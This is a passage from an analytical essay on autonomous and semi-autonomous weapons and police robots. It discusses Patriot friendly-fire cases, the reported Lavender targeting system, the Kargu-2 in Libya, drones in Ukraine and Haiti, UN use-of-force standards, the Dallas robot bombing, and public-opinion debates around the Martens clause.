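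Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She recommends more realistic testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and some controls that no language model interprets. A fixed veto like Arkin's would be one such control. But if an agent supplied the statements that the veto checks, and it described a shepherd as a fighter, the veto would not stop the weapon from firing at him.

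## Military systems already in use

A person who relies on a wrong label may do no better than a fixed veto. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to land, killing both crew members. The battery's software had labelled the jet an enemy missile.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at hostile ones. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how a Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for a missile. When the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the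 electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules too weak. It also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider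 air picture. (The board says the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.)

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed; the two people on board would then probably have survived.

In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Adding people to a decision adds little check if they all work from the same sort of radar track.

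A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. In 30 days, Patriot crews faced nine threatening ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft. This is the same problem as in the example of the market with 20 fighters, but here the army knew roughly how many friendly aircraft were flying and still used a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks.

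That procedure had benefits. The crews engaged all nine missiles, destroyed at least eight, and lost nobody to them. A crew that hesitates over every track will eventually delay engaging a real missile. The task force nevertheless recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also recorded a third case of friendly fire, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one, so the Patriot software was not the only source of such errors.

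The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were firing at an object, so compassion could not have saved it. Common sense might have, since an aircraft descending towards a busy allied air base is usually trying to land. The crew could have reasoned this way, but their training discouraged it, and they lacked the equipment that would have shown them the facts to prompt it. Common sense would have been more useful earlier, when the officers who approved the criteria and the training had months to think, than in the last minute before firing.

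The mistake recurred in December 2024, when a US Navy ship misidentified an American fighter as a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. New Lines Magazine compares these cases with a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. Such comparisons suggest what to look for, but only an inquiry like the British one can establish what the operators saw and what information the software gave them.

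### Lavender

Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza did not face imminent death, as the Patriot crews believed they did, yet some say they spent less time on each decision. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They describe Lavender as a decision-support system. It rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on how closely their data resembled those of known members. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

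About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's choices by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he had "zero added value as a human". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm from the voice that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

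This check could catch a woman carrying a fighter's phone. But B. also said that most of the system's mistakes arose when a fighter had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. A check for male voices would miss all of these mistakes. Finding out who was actually using the phone would have required common sense and taken more than 20 seconds.

If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake. The real number could be higher. B. said that officers lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when they ran short of targets, which would bring in more doubtful cases. The 90 per cent figure also measures membership of Hamas, and a member is not always a lawful target. One source said that the developers had trained the system partly on data about civil defence workers, which made it more likely to pick out civilians who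 communicated in similar ways.

Another officer defended the short checks by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior fighter. But 100 officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 in just over five weeks. The army may have had better uses for those officers, and some of the intelligence would have become outdated. Still, the checks took 20 seconds because of how many targets commanders wanted and how quickly they wanted them, not because of a fixed limit on human judgement.

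The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of every strike. Both accounts of the checks may be true, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target can be ignoring a directive that exists, but the two accounts of the software contradict each other. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes a blanket denial hard to accept, although it does not show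 how officers used such a system after October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Outside reviews have resolved little since then. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

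In August 2025 journalists published figures from a classified Israeli database. The database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when the total death toll had reached 53,000, according to the Irish Examiner's *Revealed* (2025). The journalists concluded from this that about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. ScheerPost (2025) reported that the army confirmed the database existed but called the figures incorrect. Even if the figures are right, they do not measure Lavender's accuracy, because they cover every kind of attack over 19 months and the calculation counts as civilians any fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not named.

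If the officers' account is true, better identification would also not have prevented most of the harm. They said the army preferred to bomb these men at home, usually at night, and in the first weeks allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. One officer gave the example of a fighter with ten other people in the house. Suppose 1,000 strikes each hit such a house and 100 of the targets were mistakes. The strikes would kill 10,000 relatives and neighbours. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes, saving the 100 men and 1,000 of the relatives and neighbours. The other 9,000 would still die because a person had decided in advance that their deaths were acceptable.

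Compassion could have changed the outcome here, but mainly in whoever set that number. The officer at the screen was also capable of compassion, but he was listening to a voice and could not see the family. B. had lost people on 7 October, and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His first remark is Arkin's argument, made by someone who had used such a machine, and his second is what the critics fear. The two are compatible because software without anger can still apply a policy that angry people have made, and can spare them some of the distress of carrying it out.

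### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 newspapers reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt people down on its own. They based this on a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The panel wrote that during an offensive by government forces that began in March 2020, remote-controlled drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

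The "or" leaves it unclear which kind of weapon attacked whom, and a weapon programmed to work without a radio link may still have had one. The panel did not attribute any particular attack or death to a Kargu-2. Some journalists took its phrase "significant casualties" to mean soldiers, but in context it seems to refer to air defence systems. The panel had good evidence that someone had brought the drone into Libya, which was what it needed to establish under the embargo.

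The best analysis of the gaps is an article by the journalist James Vincent, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints as a teaching case. Among the experts he consulted, Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel's wording heavily implied an autonomous attack, whereas Jack McDonald said only that the drone could be used that way, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also firing in the battle. Kallenborn added that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one with a pilot, so witnesses could not have told which they were seeing. The manufacturer had advertised machine learning that could handle targets including people. After the panel's report appeared, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

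Retreating soldiers are normally lawful targets, but they may try to surrender, and an attacker may choose to spare them. A pilot who was watching could have noticed raised hands or let a man go, but nobody could have done so if the drone was searching alone. The public evidence does not show whether a pilot was watching, so it does not support citing Libya as the first proven killing by an autonomous weapon.

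### Ukraine and the last few hundred metres

In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals, so small attack drones often lose contact with their pilots near the target. Many drones now carry *terminal guidance*, which lets the pilot lock on to a target in the video. If the link then fails, the drone keeps following that image until it hits. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

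A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because a person selected the target. But that person loses the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time a soldier can throw down his rifle, a civilian car can pull up beside an armoured vehicle, or the tracking software can switch from one vehicle to another that looks similar. This delay is much shorter than a cruise missile's flight, and an artillery shell cannot be recalled either. It matters most when the target is a fighter on foot, whose status can change much faster than a tank's if he surrenders.

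Armies can also keep the pilot connected to the drone by cable. Both sides fly drones that unwind a long fibre-optic cable behind them. Jamming cannot affect this connection, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits where the drone can go, but with this option, jamming alone does not force an army to hand the final approach to software.

Other drones may have attacked targets without human oversight. In 2023 *New Scientist* reported that Saker, a Ukrainian company, said its drones had done so on a small scale against Russian vehicles. The report relied largely on the company's word.

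Pilots with a working link to their drones use it in very different ways. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described a Russian soldier near Bakhmut who pleaded by gesture with the Ukrainian drone above his trench. The Ukrainians understood him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him into captivity. A weapon locked on to his image would have killed him. But in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. Those operators had live video that let them see whom they were attacking and judge those people's intentions, and they used it to find victims.

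Software that recognised only military vehicles might have spared the people in Kherson, but the same army could have set it to recognise civilian cars. The Bakhmut case is better evidence for keeping a person in contact with the weapon, because the outcome depended on an improvised signal. Neither case shows how often pilots accept a surrender or attack civilians.

### Russia, Iran and the Gulf, 2025 and 2026

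On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia and hit several bombers. The service said that pilots flew the drones over mobile networks, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue to designated targets. If so, people had chosen those targets long before the drones took off. A pilot attacking a parked bomber does not have to judge intent or recognise a surrender, and the bomber's surroundings change slowly, so a pilot's presence in the last few seconds would seldom have changed the result.

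Twelve days later Israel attacked Iran. The Associated Press, citing an officer who had helped choose the targets, reported that month that Israeli intelligence had used AI to search large amounts of data for them. This account leaves open how much of each AI recommendation a person checked.

By March 2026, conflicts including those in Sudan, Iran and the Gulf had raised concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons. "Semi-autonomous" can describe a drone whose pilot picks every target or one whose operator only confirms what the software proposes. The Turkish news channel Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Where it does not, people outside the armies cannot tell whether a person saw the target or whether more compassion or common sense would have changed the outcome.

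### Why the field evidence is weak

The Tornado case is the best documented of these, partly because the dead airmen were British and Britain was an ally of the United States, so the British board could examine the wreckage, the flight recorder and the statements of American witnesses. No comparable inquiry has been made public for the families in Gaza or the soldiers in Libya. Even for the Patriot, the Defense Science Board published only a summary of its report, and the full version is classified.

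Most of the other evidence comes from interested parties. Armies want to appear lawful, and manufacturers want to sell drones. Ukraine's security service had good reason to make its raid sound ingenious. Abraham's sources took a risk by talking, but an officer who regrets what he did may also find it easier to blame a machine, or his orders for using it, than himself. Some of their statements, such as B.'s defence of the statistical approach, are more credible because they go against that motive.

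The lack of a comparison is harder to overcome than the secrecy. According to Abraham's sources, Israeli officers in earlier wars spent a long time investigating each human target, but they had only a few dozen senior commanders to investigate. Nobody knows how many mistakes they would have made picking 37,000 junior fighters by hand. The army might also have attacked far fewer people without the software, so the software could have lowered the error rate and still led to many more deaths.

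Because these accidents are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a change has reduced the risk. Suppose the US Army had given Patriot operators more control and then fought a second war with another 41,000 sorties. Even if the change had not reduced the risk, and two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still expected, there would be about a one in seven chance of having none.

Armies could produce better evidence from records they may already keep. For decision-support systems, the most useful records would show how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at, and how many targets they refused. Abraham's sources describe the approvals in detail but give no refusal rate, so readers cannot tell how often officers stopped a strike.

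## Police use of force, by law and in practice

In war, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter who is asleep. Outside armed conflict, a police officer may shoot someone only because of the danger that person poses at that moment, not because of past crimes or gang membership. A police machine therefore could not rely on recognising uniforms or tanks, the easiest things for a weapon to recognise in war, and would have to predict what a particular person is about to do.

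### The rules

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana. The Principles are not a treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights relies strongly on UN standards when it judges police killings, according to Heyns's 2014 report to the UN General Assembly.

Under the Principles, officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few related cases, such as arresting someone who presents such a danger and resists. Even then, they may use firearms only if less extreme means are insufficient, and they may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must give a clear warning and time to obey it, unless that would put people at risk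 or would plainly be pointless. They must also get medical help to anyone they have hurt. Human Rights Watch summarizes the law as allowing police to kill only when the force is necessary to protect life, proportionate to the threat, and a last resort.

The officer must apply these tests to one person at a time. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to "individuate" the use of force, and contrasts it with the categorical killing that the law of war allows. Heller's main defence of autonomous weapons is that the commander has already decided whom to attack. That defence is therefore of little use in policing. A police chief cannot decide in advance that a machine may shoot bank robbers, because a robber might surrender.

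Intentions also matter more in policing than in war. In war, a lookout forced into the job is still a lawful target. Heyns told the United Nations that police have a much stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances, including the "subjective intention" of anyone they are about to use force against.

National laws are often looser than these standards, and in another 2014 report Heyns called for a concerted effort to reform them. Peter Asaro's conference draft *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016) lists some of the gaps in the United States. Some American rules let officers use force simply to make people obey lawful orders, or use lethal force against fleeing people who pose no significant risk. Asaro argues that an engineer who built those rules into a robot would be acting irresponsibly, even if the robot followed them perfectly. The rules are just as poor for human officers,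 but an officer can choose to use less force than they permit.

### A man with a knife

Suppose a passenger calls the police about a man pacing a railway platform and holding a kitchen knife. The man doesn't answer when people speak to him.

The first officer to arrive has to judge the threat. A man with a knife is an immediate danger if a child is standing next to him, but not if the platform is empty. He may be planning to stab someone or to harm himself, or he may be a cook on his way home. The officer needs common sense to notice which facts matter, and she has to infer his intentions to predict what he is likely to do. If he doesn't answer her, the reason may also be unclear. Asaro lists people who may not respond to police as a healthy adult would, including those who are deaf, mentally ill, drugged, or having a seizure or a panic attack, and mentions a deaf man whom police shot for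 failing to follow spoken orders.

The officer then warns the man and has to tell whether he has understood. If he hasn't, shouting the same words again will do little good, and she may need to lower her weapon or show him her empty hand. Talking to him takes more skill than warning him. The Principles stress training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, because an officer who learns what a man fears may be able to get him to put the knife down. To do that, she must read his intentions and convince him that she cares what happens to him.

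Waiting may be the best thing she can do. She has to realise that delay helps her, for instance by giving colleagues time to clear the platform and stop the trains. Compassion gives her a reason to accept the discomfort and risk of standing there for an hour.

If she has to use force, it must be the least that will work. A Taser is usually safer than a gun, but a man shocked at the edge of a platform may lose control of his muscles and fall onto the track. Heyns gave a similar example, of people standing on walls. Once the man drops the knife, she is no longer justified in using force. She has to notice this at once, stop, and help him if he is hurt.

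Compassion matters in war mostly because it can lead soldiers to do more than the law requires, as at Anzio. The law on policing already requires most of what compassion would lead an officer to do, since she may not kill anyone she can safely avoid killing. A police machine that followed the rules perfectly would therefore have little need of compassion. But these rules would be much harder for a machine to follow than the laws of war, because nearly every step depends on common sense or on reading intentions.

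### Threats, gestures and robots

An engineer automating these steps would face what Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, calls the "deadly design problem". Designers normally try to stop robots from harming people, but this engineer would have to decide when the robot should harm them. Asaro accepts that engineers might be able to build a system that recognises raised hands, but much subtler judgements would remain. He calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people.

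A police robot would need criteria for which movements are threatening, and Asaro asks who should set them. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, an expert went through the video frame by frame and said that a movement of King's ankle as he lay on the ground was a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Most people would have seen a man flinching from a blow. If engineers trained a robot on labels from such experts, it could score very well in tests and still treat a flinch as an attack. Asaro suggests judging gestures by what the public understands them to mean, because people need to know how to show that they are cooperating.

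Human Rights Watch adds that people may behave differently in front of a machine. They may not know what they are supposed to do, or they may show fear that the machine misclassifies as hostility. This could also make the robot's training less reliable, because most available videos of police encounters show people facing human officers. A person facing a robot might back away, wave to see whether it reacts, or reach for a phone to film it. The robot would then have to classify behaviour that was rare in its training examples, as happened when Marines somersaulted past DARPA's cameras. Engineers could collect new examples by testing the robot on volunteers, but volunteers would know that it will not shoot them and might behave differently as a result.

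Some of Human Rights Watch's other arguments have weakened. In 2014 it said nobody could programme a robot for every situation, which is true but matters less for software that learns from examples. In 2025 it saw little prospect of a machine defusing a standoff as a person can. Language models can now hold long conversations, and people often rate their written replies as compassionate. But such replies may work less well on the man on the platform, who would know he was talking to a machine. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can talk an armed and frightened person into giving up.

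### Crowds

Demonstrations make this harder. Human Rights Watch quotes a UN Human Rights Committee comment that there is "not always a clear dividing line" between peaceful and violent assemblies. A crowd may push and shove or block traffic without being violent. People may wear masks to protect their privacy, or carry mock weapons as part of their message. A peaceful march is still peaceful if counter-demonstrators attack it, so police have to work out who started a fight and who is defending themselves. If violent people are rare, most of the people an accurate detector flags will still be harmless.

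The Committee's General Comment 37, from 2020, says that police must never use autonomous weapons capable of lethal force at an assembly if no person can meaningfully intervene after deployment. This is stricter than the Committee's comment on the right to life, which left room for autonomous weapons that could comply with that right. General Comment 37 does not clearly cover an autonomous machine that sprays tear gas. In 2016 Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, proposed a wider rule requiring officers at an assembly to "remain personally in control" of the release of force. That rule would exclude the tear gas machine but not a drone whose pilot presses the button.

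Human Rights Watch also fears that armed machines would deter people from protesting. The fear is reasonable, but it also applies to remotely controlled drones. A protester who sees an armed drone overhead cannot tell whether a person is controlling it, and she would not be much reassured to learn that someone working for an abusive government was.

### A machine with no life to lose

In November 2014, a police officer shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old who had been playing with a pellet gun in a Cleveland park. The officer fired within about two seconds of arriving. The person who called the police had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. Asaro mentions the case when discussing how hard it is to tell toy guns from real ones, and doubts that a machine would do it any better than people.

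A robot might have saved the boy's life even if it had not recognised the toy, because it could have stood there and let him point it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, accepts that officers who believe they are in danger can panic or overreact, and suggests that this may have happened when an officer killed the motorist Philando Castile in 2016. Shooting experiments also show that officers make worse decisions when they are afraid. A robot can stay and keep talking even after someone has fired at it.

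The size of this advantage depends on how often anyone else is in danger. In an invented example, officers meet 1,000 harmless people who make a sudden movement, and wrongly shoot ten of them. A robot judges people no better than the officers do, but never fires to protect itself. If someone else is close enough to be at risk in 200 of the encounters, the robot can make the same mistake only in those. At the same error rate, it would wrongly shoot two people instead of ten. It would do worse than this if it frightened people into sudden movements.

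This benefit also removes much of the reason for giving the robot a gun. Officers who kill almost always say they were defending themselves, but as Asaro said in an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, "a robot has no right to self-defense." Under the UN standards, a robot alone with an armed man could not lawfully kill him to protect itself, although it might be able to if he were about to kill somebody else.

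Supporters therefore have a better case for less-lethal force. The lawyer Yana Welinder suggests that sending a robot to confront an armed suspect could make the threat less immediate and help police arrest him without deadly force. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, argues that both suspects and officers may be safer if robots help with arrests and searches. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, go further and recommend police robots to reduce misconduct, since officers would have fewer face-to-face encounters in which to misbehave.

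Critics answer that less-lethal weapons can still kill. Amnesty International (2021) argues that machines that fire plastic bullets or electric darts without effective human control are as incompatible with human rights law as those that fire ordinary bullets. Heyns warned the United Nations that officers may rely on the "less-lethal" label and not check whether they are using more force than the situation requires. He described a German automatic system that releases tear gas if intruders ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. Such an autonomous system tests only where a person is, so it would treat a burglar the same way as a lost child or a man who has had a stroke and cannot turn back.

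Robots could also lead police to use force more often. Asaro notes that American police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. If officers wrongly use force in 20 of 10,000 stops, robots with half that error rate would still hurt more people if police made 30,000 stops, because they would make 30 mistakes. Asaro expects the extra stops to fall mainly on poor and minority neighbourhoods. Police would use their data to decide to send robots there, the robots would record more offences, and the new records would seem to justify sending more robots.

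Most of the safety advantage comes from keeping people out of danger, and a remotely controlled robot does this as well as an autonomous one. An officer watching through its camera from behind a wall can also wait. Autonomy would have to offer something more, such as freedom from the officer's prejudices, but Asaro notes that machines can discriminate without anyone intending it, as when automatic taps fail to detect dark-skinned hands. The UN Principles already encourage police forces to buy shields and bullet-proof vehicles so that officers have less need of weapons. An unarmed robot with a camera and a loudspeaker fits that aim well. In 2015, police in San Jose, California, sent one with a telephone to a man holding a knife and threatening to jump off a motorway bridge, and the standoff ended peacefully.

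Heyns said in 2014 that remotely controlled police drones "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, because officers have to use minimum force and assist people who need help. A drone cannot handcuff anyone or stop bleeding. He thought autonomous weapons were worse, and in 2016 he concluded that they should have no role in policing unless people keep meaningful control. But he did not object to every automatic function. He argued that if technology gives an officer more control over force, it also gives her more responsibility. On that view, a police force that owns a robot would find it harder to justify shooting a man on the grounds that nobody could safely get near him.

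### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a demonstration in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for about two hours. They fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control, and detonated the explosive, killing him. A week later, Perlongo (2016) wrote in *What Ethics Should Guide the Use of Robots in Policing?* that the killing appeared to be unprecedented.

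Humans, not the robot, made every decision. Officers judged the threat, talked and waited before the police chief, David Brown, approved the plan. He said that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, accepted that police might properly kill with a remote-controlled robot in certain extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. It added that American constitutional law generally applies the same test whether an officer uses a robot or a gun.

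The UN standard is harder to meet. It required that killing Johnson be strictly unavoidable, and he was trapped. A comment on the blog Duck of Minerva points out that a robot able to deliver a bomb could usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade instead. That might have failed against a determined man with a rifle who claimed to have planted bombs, and failure would have put officers at risk. But the danger to them came largely from having to approach him, and the robot had removed that need. Outsiders cannot judge whether officers could have waited longer without knowing details such as his line of fire.

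Many critics worried less about Dallas itself than about what might follow. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said the time to get nervous would be when police used robots routinely. Asaro shared this concern, and said in Stanford CIS's *When Police Use Robots to Kill People* that he hoped nobody would start designing a whole series of armed police robots.

### San Francisco and Axon, 2022

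In November 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to let police use robots for deadly force. The question came up in public because a California law had required the police to submit a written policy on their military-style equipment. According to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022), the ordinance allowed such force when someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk outweighed "any other force option available". The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use them to carry explosives. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision.

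The machines that newspapers called "killer robots" were remotely controlled, like the one in Dallas, and senior officers would have had to authorise each use. The ordinance's weakness was that its test weighed the risk only against other kinds of force, while the UN Principles also require police to consider whether talking or waiting would work.

Axon, which makes the Taser, had caused a similar dispute that June. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for a small drone that could fly through a school and fire a Taser at an attacker, nine days after a gunman murdered nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A human operator would control the drone. Shortly before the announcement, a majority of the company's ethics board had voted against even a limited trial of Taser drones with police. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

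The Uvalde school shooting is one of the strongest arguments for such a drone. Officers waited in and near the corridor for over an hour while children were trapped with the gunman, and sending in a drone would not have put an officer at risk of being shot. But Smith's proposal would have required drones in very many schools, where such attacks are extremely rare and pupils are present every day. The board members who resigned also objected to the surveillance it would involve. Drones installed to stop mass shootings could also end up being used for lesser incidents, such as fights.

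The Associated Press reported in late 2022 that the Israeli army had installed remotely operated turrets at two crowded places in the occupied West Bank, the city of Hebron and a refugee camp. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target and a soldier decides when to fire, but the soldier's judgement depends on a camera picture and on whom the software is following. He is also safe from stones, which gives him less reason either to fire in fear or to hesitate before firing.

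### Armed drones since 2025

Campus Guardian Angel, a Texan company, has revived the idea of defending schools with drones, in a milder form. It keeps small drones in boxes inside schools, and pilots in a distant control room can fly them at an attacker to distract him, spray him with pepper gel or ram him. Florida set aside money for a trial in 2025. As with Axon's design, people choose the target. If a pilot picks the wrong teenager in a panicking crowd, the drone will probably injure him less than a Taser dart would.

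In 2025 a Haitian government task force, with help from foreign contractors, began attacking criminal gangs in Port-au-Prince with drones carrying explosives, and killed hundreds of people within months. In September a strike in the Cité Soleil district killed at least eight children, according to residents and a local human rights group. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said most of the strikes probably violated human rights law.

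People piloted these drones, so a rule against autonomous weapons would not have stopped the attacks. The problem was that the government treated gang members like enemy soldiers, whom it could kill for belonging to a group. Lawyers disagree about whether the violence in Haiti amounts to an armed conflict. If it does, the law of war would permit some of these attacks, though not an attack on children. The gangs control much of the capital and have killed thousands, so officers cannot easily arrest their members. Even so, a pilot who bombs a street party has not warned anyone or tried to capture them.

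### What the law says about machines

Little law addresses police use of autonomous weapons. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that states have debated autonomous weapons under the law of war for more than a decade, and that the Geneva talks leave policing out. Heyns asked the UN in 2014 to convene experts on police robots and less-lethal weapons. At an event that WILPF, a women's peace organisation, held for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he urged states to treat all such weapons as one continuum, from lethal machines in war to less-lethal ones outside it.

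In the United States, the law varies from place to place. A 2015 bill in North Dakota would have banned weapons on police drones, but legislators amended it before passing it, so police there may arm drones with Tasers and tear gas. A New York lawmaker later proposed banning armed police robots altogether. Many places have no specific rule, and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, notes that little stops a police department from deploying an armed robot today.

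The centre has drafted a policy framework that would impose a moratorium on robots that use any force, lethal or less-lethal, including robots under remote control. It gives two reasons, that American police face too little oversight and are too well protected from liability, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. The concern about oversight and liability would apply just as much to a new kind of gun. Researchers could safely study how robots affect people by having volunteers meet an unarmed robot and an unarmed officer in the same staged encounters and recording how the volunteers behave.

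## What the public and professionals think

Public protest can change policy, as it did in San Francisco. Public feeling may also carry legal weight in the law of war, because of a clause that the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Delegates could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population, and his clause offered some protection to people the new treaty did not cover.

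### The Martens clause

The modern version of the Martens Clause, in Additional Protocol I, says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants are still protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) argues that autonomous weapons violate the principles of humanity because machines feel no compassion, and the dictates of public conscience because most people and many governments object to them.

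Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies, a guide to interpreting unclear rules, or a source of law in its own right. Public revulsion alone could make a weapon unlawful only in the last case. The clause also covers only gaps in existing law, so a government that thinks existing law already covers autonomous weapons, as Britain did in 2013, can argue that the clause does not apply. Human Rights Watch replies that the clause at least gives states a moral standard for judging new weapons.

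The organisation admits that poll answers depend on the question and may not reflect any moral thought, so it also counts the views of governments and of experts, who have considered the matter for longer. But experts who sign open letters are a self-selected group, and a list of people calling for a ban leaves out Arkin and Heller, who have also thought about autonomous weapons for years.

### An argument about a poll

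In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards fully autonomous weapons, and 55 per cent were opposed. Opposition was stronger among people who were better educated or followed the news, so ignorance alone does not explain it. In 2017 the polling company Ipsos found 56 per cent opposed across 25 countries. Views differed widely between countries, with 69 per cent of Russians opposed and 60 per cent of Indians in favour.

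In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) describes how he tested the firmness of public opposition to autonomous weapons. He asked some Americans a plain question and had others first read scenarios that varied whether the weapons would protect American troops and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was too early to cite public opposition as proof that these weapons violate the Martens clause.

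In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had not measured public conscience. She argued that conscience stops people from doing whatever is useful, but he had asked them to consider only usefulness. More Americans accept torture when a question assumes that it works, but most still reject it. She also objected that he had not tested unfavourable scenarios, such as a weapon malfunctioning. Horowitz replied that people already opposed the weapons, so he wanted to know whether favourable information could change their minds.

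Carpenter reports that 48 per cent of the people who got Horowitz's plain question opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. She adds that 50 per cent were still opposed after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective. If so, the extra support probably came from people who had been unsure, since opposition hardly changed.

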